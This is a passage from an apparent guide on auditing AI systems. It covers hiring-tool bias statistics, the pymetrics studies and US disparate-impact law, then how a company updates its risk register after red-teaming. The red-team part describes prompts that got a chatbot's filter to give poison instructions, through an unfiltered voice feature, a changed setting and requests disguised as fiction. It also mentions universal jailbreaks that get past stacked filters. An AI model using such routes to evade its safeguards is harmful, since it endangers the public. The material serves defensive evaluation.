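The result is significant even though the selection rates are close, at 30% and 28%, and the impact ratio is high, at 0.93. An ordinary audit of 1,000 men and 1,000 different women with the same rates would have given a z of only about 1.0. Pairing removes the other differences between applicants, so a small effect of the marker is much easier to detect.

However, a paired test can miss most of the ways a tool disadvantages a group. If Entry B's tool lowers scores for career breaks, and more women than men have taken one, changing the name from James to Jane doesn't change the score because the break is still there. Some tools have no demographic marker to change. The pymetrics models scored people on how they played online games, which didn't overtly contain demographic information, but Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact.

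### Comparing errors

A third kind of audit compares how often the tool is wrong about each group. For applicants, the most important error is usually the rejection of someone who could have done the job well. To count these errors, the auditor needs to know who would have succeeded, but employers normally learn that only about the people they hire. As a substitute, the auditor can use the recruiters' ratings proposed earlier for Entry B or interview a random sample of the people the tool rejected.

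Suppose the company has somehow obtained reliable answers for 100 men and 100 women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Able to do the job | 60 | 40 |
| Able and recommended | 48 | 32 |
| Unable but recommended | 8 | 12 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 44% |
| Able applicants the tool rejected | 20% | 20% |
| Unable applicants the tool recommended | 20% | 20% |
| Recommended applicants who are able | 86% | 73% |

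The tool makes both kinds of error equally often for men and women. But the impact ratio is 44 / 56, or 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule. A recommendation is also less reliable for a woman than for a man, so a recruiter who notices this may start to trust its recommendations of women less.

These results conflict because different shares of the two groups are able to do the job. A perfect tool would recommend only the 60 able men and 40 able women, and its impact ratio would still be 0.67. To recommend 50 of each, it would have to reject 10 able men and recommend 10 women who couldn't do the job. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but it can't make all the measures equal while the groups differ in this way.

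The choice of measure depends partly on whether the company trusts the figures of 60 and 40. If they come from managers who underrate women, equal error rates would only mean that the tool has copied the managers' bias. The impact ratio doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of ability, so it makes sense to calculate it first. If it is low, comparing error rates can help show whether the tool is rejecting women who could do the job.

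### Running the audit with and without the correction

To test Entry B's claim that the correction at least halves the shortfall from equal rates, the company also runs the uncorrected version on the same applications. Suppose this version recommends 50 of the 100 men and 25 of the 100 women:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
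| With the correction | 50 | 38 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The correction reduces the shortfall from 0.50 to 0.24, which removes 1 − (0.24 / 0.50), or 52%, of it. The control therefore works as the company said it would, but the tool still misses the 0.8 threshold. The company needs a stronger correction or an additional control.

Because both versions assess the same people, the company can use McNemar's test again. If 15 women gained a recommendation after the correction and 2 lost theirs, z is (15 − 2) / √(15 + 2), or about 3.2. The effect of the correction on women is significant even though the remaining gap between men and women isn't. The auditor should check for changes among men too, because a ratio can also rise when the tool recommends fewer men.

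The pymetrics study shows the risk of relying on tests done before deployment. The vendor tried to remove bias from each model before employers used it, and outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics funded, found that the seven models they inspected had been built to avoid adverse impact. Yet once real people applied, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten positions. The debiasing was not enough to prevent this, though it may have prevented much larger gaps. The study can't show whether it did, because it didn't compare the models employers used with versions that lacked the correction.

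### The dispute over disparate impact

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines build on the disparate-impact doctrine of *Griggs*, which doesn't require proof of intent to discriminate. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. A worker must first prove that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, but still loses if it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

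The federal government now opposes much of this. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal outcomes alone, whatever the employer's likely intent.

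The Office mainly argues that employers who fear such liability will make decisions by race to avoid it. It cites New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. It would presume that hiring tests are related to the job and require workers to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists.

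A group of former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal in July, summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, since its 1964 text also covers practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, and that the Supreme Court has long enforced both kinds of claim without finding a conflict. They say the Office relies too much on an opinion that only Justice Scalia signed and offers no evidence that the disparate impact doctrine pushes employers into decisions based on race. They regard the doctrine as one of the few legal reasons for employers to check whether an AI screening tool creates unjustified barriers.

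The Office's opinion doesn't change Title VII or bind the courts, and Husch Blackwell notes that workers can still sue. Workers who complain to the EEOC will probably find it harder to win, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*. The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC projected final action in its agenda for November 2026, and that other agencies could keep applying them.

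For Entry B, the correction may now be a greater legal risk than the audit. The Office treats even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if an employer makes them to alter the racial balance, and Entry B's correction gives extra weight to people because of their group. But if the company drops it, the applicants the correction was meant to help could sue. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion can also make it harder to decide whether to keep testing for disparate impact. Employers covered by Local Law 144 still have to calculate and publish their impact ratios every year.

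## What a bias audit can miss

A bias audit covers only the jobs, groups and decisions that the auditor chose to count and had data on, which can leave out a lot. In the pymetrics case, for example, models that had passed checks for bias still produced disparities among real applicants.

### How pymetrics corrected its models

Pymetrics scored job applicants on online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how pymetrics built a model for each employer. Typically, 50 to 100 of the employer's best performers in the job played the games. Pymetrics then trained the model to distinguish their play from that of a sample of past players, who stood in for the likely applicants.

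For the control, pymetrics next set aside a "bias group", usually of more than 10,000 past players who had reported their sex and ethnicity, with equal proportions from each demographic group. It searched for the set of game measurements that gave the most accurate and least biased model, using the bias group to measure bias. It deployed a model only if the lowest pass rate of any demographic group was at least 80% of the highest. The model had to meet this standard both when the cut-off passed the top half of players and when it passed the top 30%.

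Wilson and colleagues audited this process in the summer of 2020. They read the code, inspected the files for seven completed models and had the full data for one. They also attacked the control by feeding the software manipulated data about an employer's staff, as a client who wanted a biased model might do. Every biased model they produced failed the checks. The software didn't stop an employee from uploading an unchecked model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors concluded that pymetrics passed.

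The pymetrics audit gave good evidence about the control's design, but not about its operating effectiveness. The auditors had agreed not to examine combinations of sex and race, and they left out the annual tests that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use. They also couldn't confirm that the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job, but they considered the annual tests a reasonable precaution because pymetrics said it withdrew any model that failed one.

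### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues analysed data on 1,746 positions from December 2018 to December 2022. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, well above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published pooled results that also raised no concern.

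Bommasani and colleagues got a different result when they analysed each position separately. They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 to analyse for Black applicants. Of these, 136 showed adverse impact before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and 82 (the 10.6% reported earlier) did afterwards.

The correction they used, called Benjamini-Hochberg, ranks the tests by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The limit for the test ranked k out of m is:

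Limit = (k / m) × 0.05

With 772 tests, the limit is about 0.00006 for the smallest p-value and 0.0065 for the hundredth smallest. The method finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, and counts that test and every test with a smaller p-value as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%, but the share among the 82 positions may be higher, because the method doesn't account for always choosing the group with the highest rate as the comparison.

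Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives this figure as a share of applicants, but 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the positions. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of the positions analysed showed adverse impact, and these received 14.7% of their applications. If pymetrics had recommended both groups at the rate of the most recommended group in each of these positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

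Several explanations fit these results. Job applicants may have played the games differently from the bias group. Because pymetrics used the bias group both to choose a model and to check it, some models may also have passed partly by luck, although this effect should be small with 10,000 players. Some of the 82 positions may have used models that pymetrics withdrew after an annual test, in which case the tests worked, but only after the models had screened applicants.

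Adverse impact doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the applicants could have done the jobs and couldn't tell whether an equally useful model with less adverse impact was available. Their results also come from one vendor with an unusual method, so they may not apply to tools that read CVs.

### How pooling jobs hides a disparity

Suppose a company uses one tool for two jobs, and 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y apply for each:

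| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the groups' selection rates are equal when the jobs are pooled. That equality doesn't help an applicant from group Y who wanted Job 1. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for jobs in finance.

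Pooling the pymetrics data diluted the worst positions with many others, though the gaps didn't cancel out completely. Grouping the positions by broad occupation still hid nearly all of the adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation where any group's ratio fell below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Pooling can also create a disparity that isn't present in any job. Suppose a company selects 60% of applicants from both groups for Job 1 and 20% from both for Job 2. If 80 people from group X apply for Job 1 and 20 for Job 2, while group Y does the reverse, the company selects 52 people from group X and 28 from group Y. The pooled ratio is 0.54, although the selection rates within each job are equal. An employer that relied on this figure might try to correct a tool that didn't have this fault.

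New York's Local Law 144 doesn't prevent either mistake, because it lets auditors combine data from different jobs and even different employers. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits they studied. They also found identical results in audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington published for tools from the vendor HireVue, and think these results probably came from the same analyses. An employer can therefore comply with the law by publishing an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

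Entry B's claim is similarly unclear about whether the 0.8 threshold applies to each job or to all jobs together. If the company uses the tool for more than one job, it should add "for each job" to the claim.

### Small and overlapping groups

Auditing each job separately leaves fewer people in each comparison. Suppose the tool recommends 50 of 100 white applicants and 9 of 30 Black applicants for a job. The impact ratio is only 0.6, but z is about 1.93, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The analysis of the pymetrics data for Black applicants left out 974 of the 1,746 positions. The lack of a finding for those positions is not evidence that the models treated Black applicants equally.

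The auditor can compare applicants within each job and then add up the results across jobs. In the example, the tool recommended 59 of 130 people, or 45%. At that rate it would have recommended about 13.6 of the 30 Black applicants, which is 4.6 more than it did. If ten jobs had the same result, the total shortfall would be 46 and the combined z would be about 6.1, which is very hard to explain by chance. Gaps in opposite directions would still cancel out, so the auditor also needs to report each job's result.

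Combining categories such as race and gender makes the groups smaller still. In the pymetrics data, 43.8% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and 35.4% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against Black men. The figure for Black applicants as a whole was 25.9%. Part of the increase may arise because each group's rate was compared with the highest rate among a larger number of smaller groups.

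The 2020 audit left out these combinations because the EEOC did not treat them as protected categories. pymetrics was interested in testing them, but Wilson and colleagues explain that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could have led to a legal dispute. Local Law 144 requires the combinations, but audits frequently left out the ratios for Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander applicants and for American Indian or Alaska Native applicants because of the law's 2% exemption.

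Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed covered only sex, race and ethnicity, the categories the law requires, and not age, disability or pregnancy. The claim for Entry B also covers only these categories, so the company could meet it even if its tool rejected nearly everyone over 50.

### Applicants whose group is unknown

In 83% of the audits under Local Law 144, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Several audits had far more applicants with missing information than without. The usual calculation leaves these applicants out, which is harmless only if the tool treated them much like the others in their group.

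Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change a result. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and the group of another x applicants is unknown. If all x belong to this group, its true selection rate lies between two extremes:

Lowest rate = s / (n + x)

Highest rate = (s + x) / (n + x)

If the tool selected 40 of 100 applicants known to be women, and the sex of another 60 applicants is unknown, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 25% (40 / 160) to 62.5% (100 / 160). Both figures assume that all 60 are women; the tool selected none of them in the first case and all of them in the second. If the rate for men is 50%, the reported impact ratio of 0.8 could actually be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.25.

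The applicants who don't answer are unlikely to all belong to one group. A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants are divided between the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If half the known applicants are women, then 30 of the 60 unknown applicants are too, the rate for women lies between 31% and 54%, and the ratio lies between 0.62 and 1.08.

Of the impact ratios that Gerchick and colleagues tested, 70% could have been below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption and 28% under the milder one. Both figures include possibilities that may be very unlikely, so they don't estimate how many tools break the four-fifths rule. But they show that many passing results depended on people the auditors hadn't counted.

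An employer can narrow the range because it knows which applicants of unknown sex the tool selected. Suppose the tool selected 24 of the 60 and rejected 36. The selection rate for women is lowest if all 36 rejected applicants were women and all 24 selected ones were men, which gives 40 / 136, or 29%. It is highest if all 24 selected applicants were women and all 36 rejected ones were men, which gives 64 / 124, or 52%.

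The auditor should recalculate the men's rate too. If the tool selected 50 of 100 known men, counting the 24 unknown applicants as selected men raises the men's rate to 74 / 124, or 60%. The ratio then falls to 0.49, slightly lower than the earlier worst case of 0.5, which held the men's rate at 50%.

Worst-case limits on selection rates are useless when most of the information is missing. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data didn't report their race, and only 3.6% reported being Black. By the worst-case formula, the pooled selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from about 3% to 97%. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the adverse impact, partly because missing data led them to exclude many positions. But in the positions they did analyse, the missing data could have shifted the ratios in either direction.

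The best solution is to collect demographic information from more applicants. In 2020, pymetrics told its auditors that over 75% of players completed its survey on sex and ethnicity, but only 40.2% of the applicants in the later data had reported their race. One likely reason is that employers could decide whether pymetrics could ask. The company behind Entry B should check how many of its applicants have reported their ethnicity before it promises an audit by ethnic group.

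### Audits that a useless tool would pass

An auditor can avoid the problem of missing data by using invented applicants, but a pass may then be meaningless. Some audits under Local Law 144 used randomly generated scores. Such scores put roughly the same share of each group above the median, so with enough invented applicants the impact ratios will be close to 1 however the real tool behaves. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

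A real tool that selected people at random would pass for the same reason. An impact ratio doesn't measure how well a tool finds people who can do the job. Wilson and colleagues did not investigate whether the pymetrics games predicted job performance, a question they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists. An employer therefore needs separate evidence that its tool works, and the ability ratings proposed earlier for Entry B could provide some of it.

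### Decisions before and after the tool

A tool can pass an audit although the hiring process as a whole would fail. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job. The tool recommends 100 of the men and 90 of the women, and a recruiter then interviews some of those it recommended:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's recommendations | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.90 |
| Recruiter's choices | 60 of 100 | 45 of 90 | 0.83 |
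| Whole process | 60 of 200 | 45 of 200 | 0.75 |

The ratio for the whole process is the product of the other two (0.90 × 0.83 = 0.75), so the process fails the four-fifths rule even though each step passes it. The whole process can also pass when the tool fails, if a recruiter corrects a disparity that the tool created.

Bommasani and colleagues didn't know how recruiters had used the recommendations. They cite conflicting research on what usually happens. In some studies, employers who followed an algorithm's recommendations found better or less traditional candidates, but another study found that people's judgements were more discriminatory with algorithmic recommendations than without them. The company should therefore measure the effect of its own recruiters.

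An audit of scored applications also leaves out anyone who gave up halfway through an online test, so it can't detect whether one group gave up more often. Wilson and colleagues found a hint of this problem in the data for one pymetrics model, where the pattern of missing games differed significantly between Black players and both Asian and white players. They tried several ways of filling in the missing values, and the choice made little difference to the model's impact ratios. But this test covered only players whose records pymetrics had kept, and by default it removed anyone who had missed more than two games.

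An audit of one employer also can't detect whether other employers are rejecting the same people. About 10% of the applicants who applied to four positions through pymetrics weren't recommended for any of them. Pymetrics declined to recommend 41.8% of applications overall, so if the four decisions had been independent, only about 3% of these applicants (0.418⁴) would have been rejected every time. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% weren't recommended for any, though this group had only 522 people.

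One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a person who scored badly on one employer's model was likely to score badly on similar ones. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model. By comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the earlier study of invented applications to 108 large US firms and found that repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if each firm had decided independently.

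When the researchers had 495 of pymetrics' models score a random sample of 939 applicants, at least 52 models recommended each applicant, so the pattern didn't shut any of them out of work completely. But people apply for only a few jobs. In a simulation with more realistic choices, an applicant had to apply to 25 positions to have less than a 0.1% chance of being rejected by all of them. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. An employer can't fix this alone, but it can ask its vendor whether other companies use the same model.

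### Anti-bias instructions in realistic conditions

Some companies screen applicants with a general-purpose language model, and their only control against bias may be an instruction to ignore race and sex. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how well such instructions work. They took 111 real CVs from people in information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked several models whether to interview each candidate. They tried four instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

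With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the interview rates that GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to Black and white candidates differed by 6 to 9 percentage points. For Mistral Small, a model that anyone can download, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

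The effect was hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever the researchers found a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large after they removed Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause.

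The same gap in interview rates can be much more serious when an employer interviews few applicants. Karvonen and Marks report gaps of up to about 12 percentage points. A 12-point gap gives an impact ratio of 0.8 if the two groups' interview rates are 60% and 48%, but 0.4 if they are 20% and 8%.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so a recruiter who read it wouldn't have noticed the bias. Bias can also remain after names are removed. When the researchers added membership of a college's alumni group to anonymous CVs, the models they tested favoured candidates from historically Black colleges.

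Editing the model worked better than instructing it. Karvonen and Marks identified the patterns in a model's internal activity that differed most between Black and white candidates, and between men and women. They then adjusted that activity to a neutral midpoint while the model read each CV. In the models they could edit, this reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points and lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. A company that rents access to a commercial model usually can't make this edit.

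Newer models have replaced the ones in this study and may follow anti-bias instructions more reliably. The study also compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, and its prompts generally lacked a detailed job description. Even so, all the models it covered would have passed its simple test. A company that relies on an anti-bias instruction should therefore run its paired tests with the exact prompt it uses for real applicants, including the company description and any limit on how many candidates to accept.

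## Changing the risk register after a test

A finding is a recorded test result that calls for a decision. Suppose a red team sends 520 independent prompts to Entry A's chatbot, and six of them produce instructions for a poison. The company has to confirm the six results, work out why the filter failed and correct the residual risk in the register. Then someone has to decide what to do about the corrected risk.

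### Confirming the finding and locating the fault

The testers first repeat each of the six prompts several times on the same versions of the chatbot and filter. A prompt that works only one time in ten is still a finding, because an attacker can repeat it. A chemist then reads the answers to judge how severe they are. Suppose all six prompts produce working recipes that are hard to find elsewhere.

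The log should contain the filter's decision on each request. If a decision is missing, the request never reached the filter. Either the company never installed a filter for that kind of request, so the control was absent, or a later change disconnected the filter, so the control failed in operation. If the filter did assess the request and let it through, the company can send the same request to a copy of the filter set up exactly as specified. If the copy blocks it, the live filter isn't running as designed. If the copy also lets it through, the design is at fault.

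In this example, the six prompts have three different causes:

| Prompts | Evidence | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No filter decision in the log, because the chatbot's new voice feature never had a filter | Control absent | Connect the filter to the voice feature |
| 2 | The live filter let them through, but the copy blocked them | Bad operation: someone changed a setting, and the filter now skips long messages | Restore the setting |
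| 1 | Both the live filter and the copy let it through | Bad design: the filter misses requests disguised as fiction | Retrain the filter |

If the red team had reported only that "the filter failed", the company might have paid for retraining, which would have fixed one of the six. The company should also ask how the voice feature launched without a filter, since the same gap in its launch process may affect other products. NIST recommends this kind of root-cause analysis whenever a failure leads an organisation to bypass or switch off a system.

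### Revising the residual risk in Entry A

Suppose the company expects 10,000 harmful attempts a year, and the developer's description of the filter gives a block rate of 99.9%. The register would then imply 10 successful attempts a year. The test changes that number:

| Evidence | Failure rate | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's description | 0.1% | 10 |
| 520 prompts, no failures | At most 0.57% | Up to 57 |
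| 520 prompts, six failures | 1.15% (95% interval 0.42% to 2.5%) | About 115 (roughly 42 to 250) |

Six failures in 520 prompts contradict the developer's figure, because a filter that blocked 99.9% of such prompts would let six or more through less than once in 50,000 tests. Even a test with no failures would not have confirmed the figure, because by the upper bound explained earlier, that result would have been consistent with 10 successes a year and also with nearly six times as many.

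These estimates assume that the test prompts resemble real attempts, and the interval doesn't account for any mismatch. Suppose only eight of the 520 prompts used the voice feature, but 5% of real attempts do. That would be 500 attempts a year with no filter. If 40% of them succeed, as in the earlier test with the filter off, the voice feature alone would produce 200 successes a year. The figure of 10,000 attempts is also an assumption, and doubling it doubles every number in the last column.

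After engineers have repaired the first two faults, the entry should keep the higher figure until a retest shows that the repairs work. Counting only the one remaining failure before then would cut the estimate to about 19 based on untested repairs.

On the company's scale, the measured rate of 1.15% would leave Entry A's score at 10, but the upper end of the interval, which is above 2%, would raise it to 15. If the company decided before the test to score severe risks by the upper end, Entry A is now above its limit of 10.

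### Choosing a response and a deadline

Because Entry A exceeds the company's limit, the entry's owner shouldn't be able to accept the risk without approval from someone more senior. Transferring the risk, for example by buying insurance, would cover some of the company's losses but wouldn't make a poisoning less likely. The remaining options are to reduce the risk or stop the activity that causes it.

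NIST says an organisation may need to switch off a system or part of it if, for example, a risk exceeds its tolerance, a repair is beyond its capacity, or it can't reduce an impending risk in time. The company can switch off the voice feature today and leave the text chatbot running. NIST also advises organisations to preserve the evidence and set criteria for bringing a component back. If the company writes these criteria before it switches the feature off, commercial pressure is less likely to shape them.

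Some developers leave themselves more discretion. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) provides for risk owners, but it says only that the company "may" temporarily shut down a system if running it would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk, and "may" conduct a review after an incident. With this wording, an outsider couldn't easily show that xAI had broken either commitment.

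The deadline should depend on how much harm could occur before it. At 115 successes a year, a 30-day deadline for all the repairs would allow nearly ten more, about as many as the company originally expected in a year. A reasonable plan would be to switch off the voice feature the same day, restore the setting within a week and retrain the filter within 30 days. Each repair also needs a named person to carry it out. If the filter comes from a supplier, only the supplier may be able to retrain it, so the contract should set a deadline for such repairs.

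### Revising Entry B and splitting off one job

Entry B's score of 4 assumes a likelihood of 1. To revise that likelihood, the company has to decide what its likelihood scores mean for a bias audit. Suppose 1 means that every group's impact ratio is at least 0.9, 2 means that the lowest is at least 0.8, 3 means at least 0.7 and 4 means at least 0.5. The audit found a ratio of 0.76 for women, so the likelihood rises to 3 and the score to 12, which is also above the company's limit.

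The uncorrected tool had a ratio of 0.50, which gives a likelihood of 4 and an inherent risk of 16, as the register already recorded. The control therefore reduces the risk from 16 to only 12, instead of to 4.

Now suppose the 200 applicants in the audit had applied for two different jobs:

| | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1.0 |
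| Analyst | 25 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 0.52 |
| Both jobs | 50 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 0.76 |

The whole disparity comes from the analyst job, where the gap is statistically significant (z is about 2.5), although the gap in the pooled data isn't. The job's ratio of 0.52 gives it a likelihood of 4 and a residual risk of 16, the same as the inherent risk. To find out whether the correction did anything to help women who applied for this job, the company needs the uncorrected tool's results for the same job.

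A single entry with a score of 12 would be too low for the analyst job and too high for customer service. It could also lead the company to strengthen the correction for both jobs, which would disturb recommendations that are already equal and might increase the legal risk of giving people extra weight because of their group. The analyst job should have its own entry because it needs a different response and probably a different owner.

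An employer with hundreds of jobs can't manage a separate entry for each. It could keep one general entry and add separate entries only for jobs that exceed its limit after a correction for false alarms. In the pymetrics data, this approach would have produced 82 separate entries for adverse impact against Black applicants, while the pooled ratio of 0.90 would have produced none.

After both tests, the register might look like this:

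| Field | Entry A: public chatbot | Entry B: screening for customer service | Entry C: screening for analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | 6 successes in 520 prompts | Impact ratio for women 1.0 | Impact ratio for women 0.52 |
| Old residual risk | 2 × 5 = 10 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 4 = 4, as part of Entry B |
| New residual risk | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 4 = 4, provisional | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Response | Switch off the voice feature and repair the filter | Keep using the tool and audit more applications | Stop using the tool for this job |
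| Owner | Head of customer products | Head of recruitment | Finance director |
| Deadline | Same day for the voice feature, 7 and 30 days for the repairs | Next quarter | Same day, with a decision on a replacement within 60 days |

Entry B's rating is provisional because 50 men and 50 women are too few to settle it. Their results are compatible with an underlying ratio as low as about 0.68, which would put the job above the limit.

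### Adding a risk that nobody had listed

Red-teamers often notice problems they weren't looking for. Suppose one of Entry A's testers asks for a poison recipe and instead receives part of another customer's conversation. No entry in the register covers this kind of leak. If the tester can report only whether they got the recipe, the attempt will be recorded as a failure and the company may never learn about the leak.

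NIST calls for procedures to respond to and recover from previously unknown risks. The company should give the leak its own entry instead of filing it under Entry A just because the same chatbot caused it. The new entry has no control yet, so its inherent and residual risks are equal. The likelihood score is only a guess, because one accidental discovery is poor evidence of how often leaks occur. The owner should therefore first search the logs for other leaks. The company should also check any other product that stores conversations in the same way.

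Large AI developers don't commit to this process in detail either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, scored 12 companies' published policies on catastrophic risks from their models. Each policy was scored from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. None scored above 10% for a process to identify new kinds of risk, or for a commitment to use red-team findings to update the company's models of how harm could happen.

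### When two controls fail on the same requests

The company might respond to Entry A's failures by adding a second filter. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes how developers do this on a larger scale, combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one fails. The hard part of updating the register is judging how much the combined safeguards reduce the risk.

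The share of harmful requests that gets past two filters depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If each filter misses 5%, together they miss 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05) when their mistakes are independent, but 5% when they miss exactly the same requests. With 10,000 attempts a year, 25 would succeed in the first case and 500 in the second. The combined rate can be lower than 0.25% if each filter is good at catching what the other misses.

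Filters are likely to share weaknesses if their developers trained them on similar examples or built them on the same model. A universal jailbreak may get past both. The company can measure the overlap by sending the second filter the requests that the first one missed. If the first filter misses 26 of 520 requests and the second misses 10 of those 26, the combined miss rate is 10 / 520, or 1.9%. This is almost eight times the rate that multiplying the two filters' separate miss rates would give.

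A small test can't confirm the benefit of independence. Even if none of 520 test prompts gets past both filters, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, more than twice the hoped-for 0.25%. The company would need about 1,200 independent prompts with no failures to support the 0.25% figure.

Multiplying the failure rates of controls that share a weakness understates the risk, and the error grows with each control in the register. If a company lists five controls that each stop 90% of attempts and multiplies their failure rates, it will expect one success in 100,000 attempts. If all five share one weakness, the actual rate could be one in ten. Until the company has tested the controls together, it should base the residual risk on the strongest single control and treat any further reduction as unproven.

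### From attackers' effort to an estimate of harm

If 115 attempts a year succeed, the AI assistant would probably add fewer than 115 poisonings, because many people who get a recipe may never use it and some would have found one elsewhere. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* uses an "uplift model" to estimate how much harm an assistant adds. Its central idea is that safeguards slow attackers down, and attackers who run out of patience give up.

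The model first estimates risk as:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts a year, and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers.

The developer calculates this risk twice, once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift, which the developer compares with a threshold. Experts estimate the attempts, the damage, attackers' patience and the chance of success without AI. Tests of what the model can do help to estimate the chance of success with an unprotected assistant. The red team's effort curves, described earlier, then show how much the safeguards slow the attacker down:

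p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

An attacker needs r answers and makes Q requests a week, so without safeguards the work takes r/Q weeks. Getting past the safeguards for those requests adds E(r) weeks, which delays the attacker but doesn't change the chance of success.

Suppose an attacker makes ten requests a week and the safeguards double the time needed. Fifty requests take five weeks with an unprotected assistant and ten weeks with a protected one, so ten weeks with the protected assistant give the same chance of success as five weeks with the unprotected one. Here is an invented example with 100 attempts a year:

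| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts a year | Chance of success without AI | With an unprotected assistant | With a protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 70 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 weeks | 20 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 20 weeks | 10 | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

The protected assistant adds 0.4 successes a year (0.7 − 0.3). If each success causes $10 million of damage, the uplift is $4 million a year, below a threshold of, say, $5 million. The unprotected assistant would add $34 million a year.

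### Testing the model's weakest inputs

A red team can't measure attackers' patience, and a small error in estimating it can reverse the decision. Suppose 20 of the 100 attackers, rather than 10, would keep going for 20 weeks, leaving 10 who would stop after 10 weeks. The uplift rises to 0.65 successes, or $6.5 million, and the assistant no longer meets the threshold, even though the safeguards and the red team's results are unchanged.

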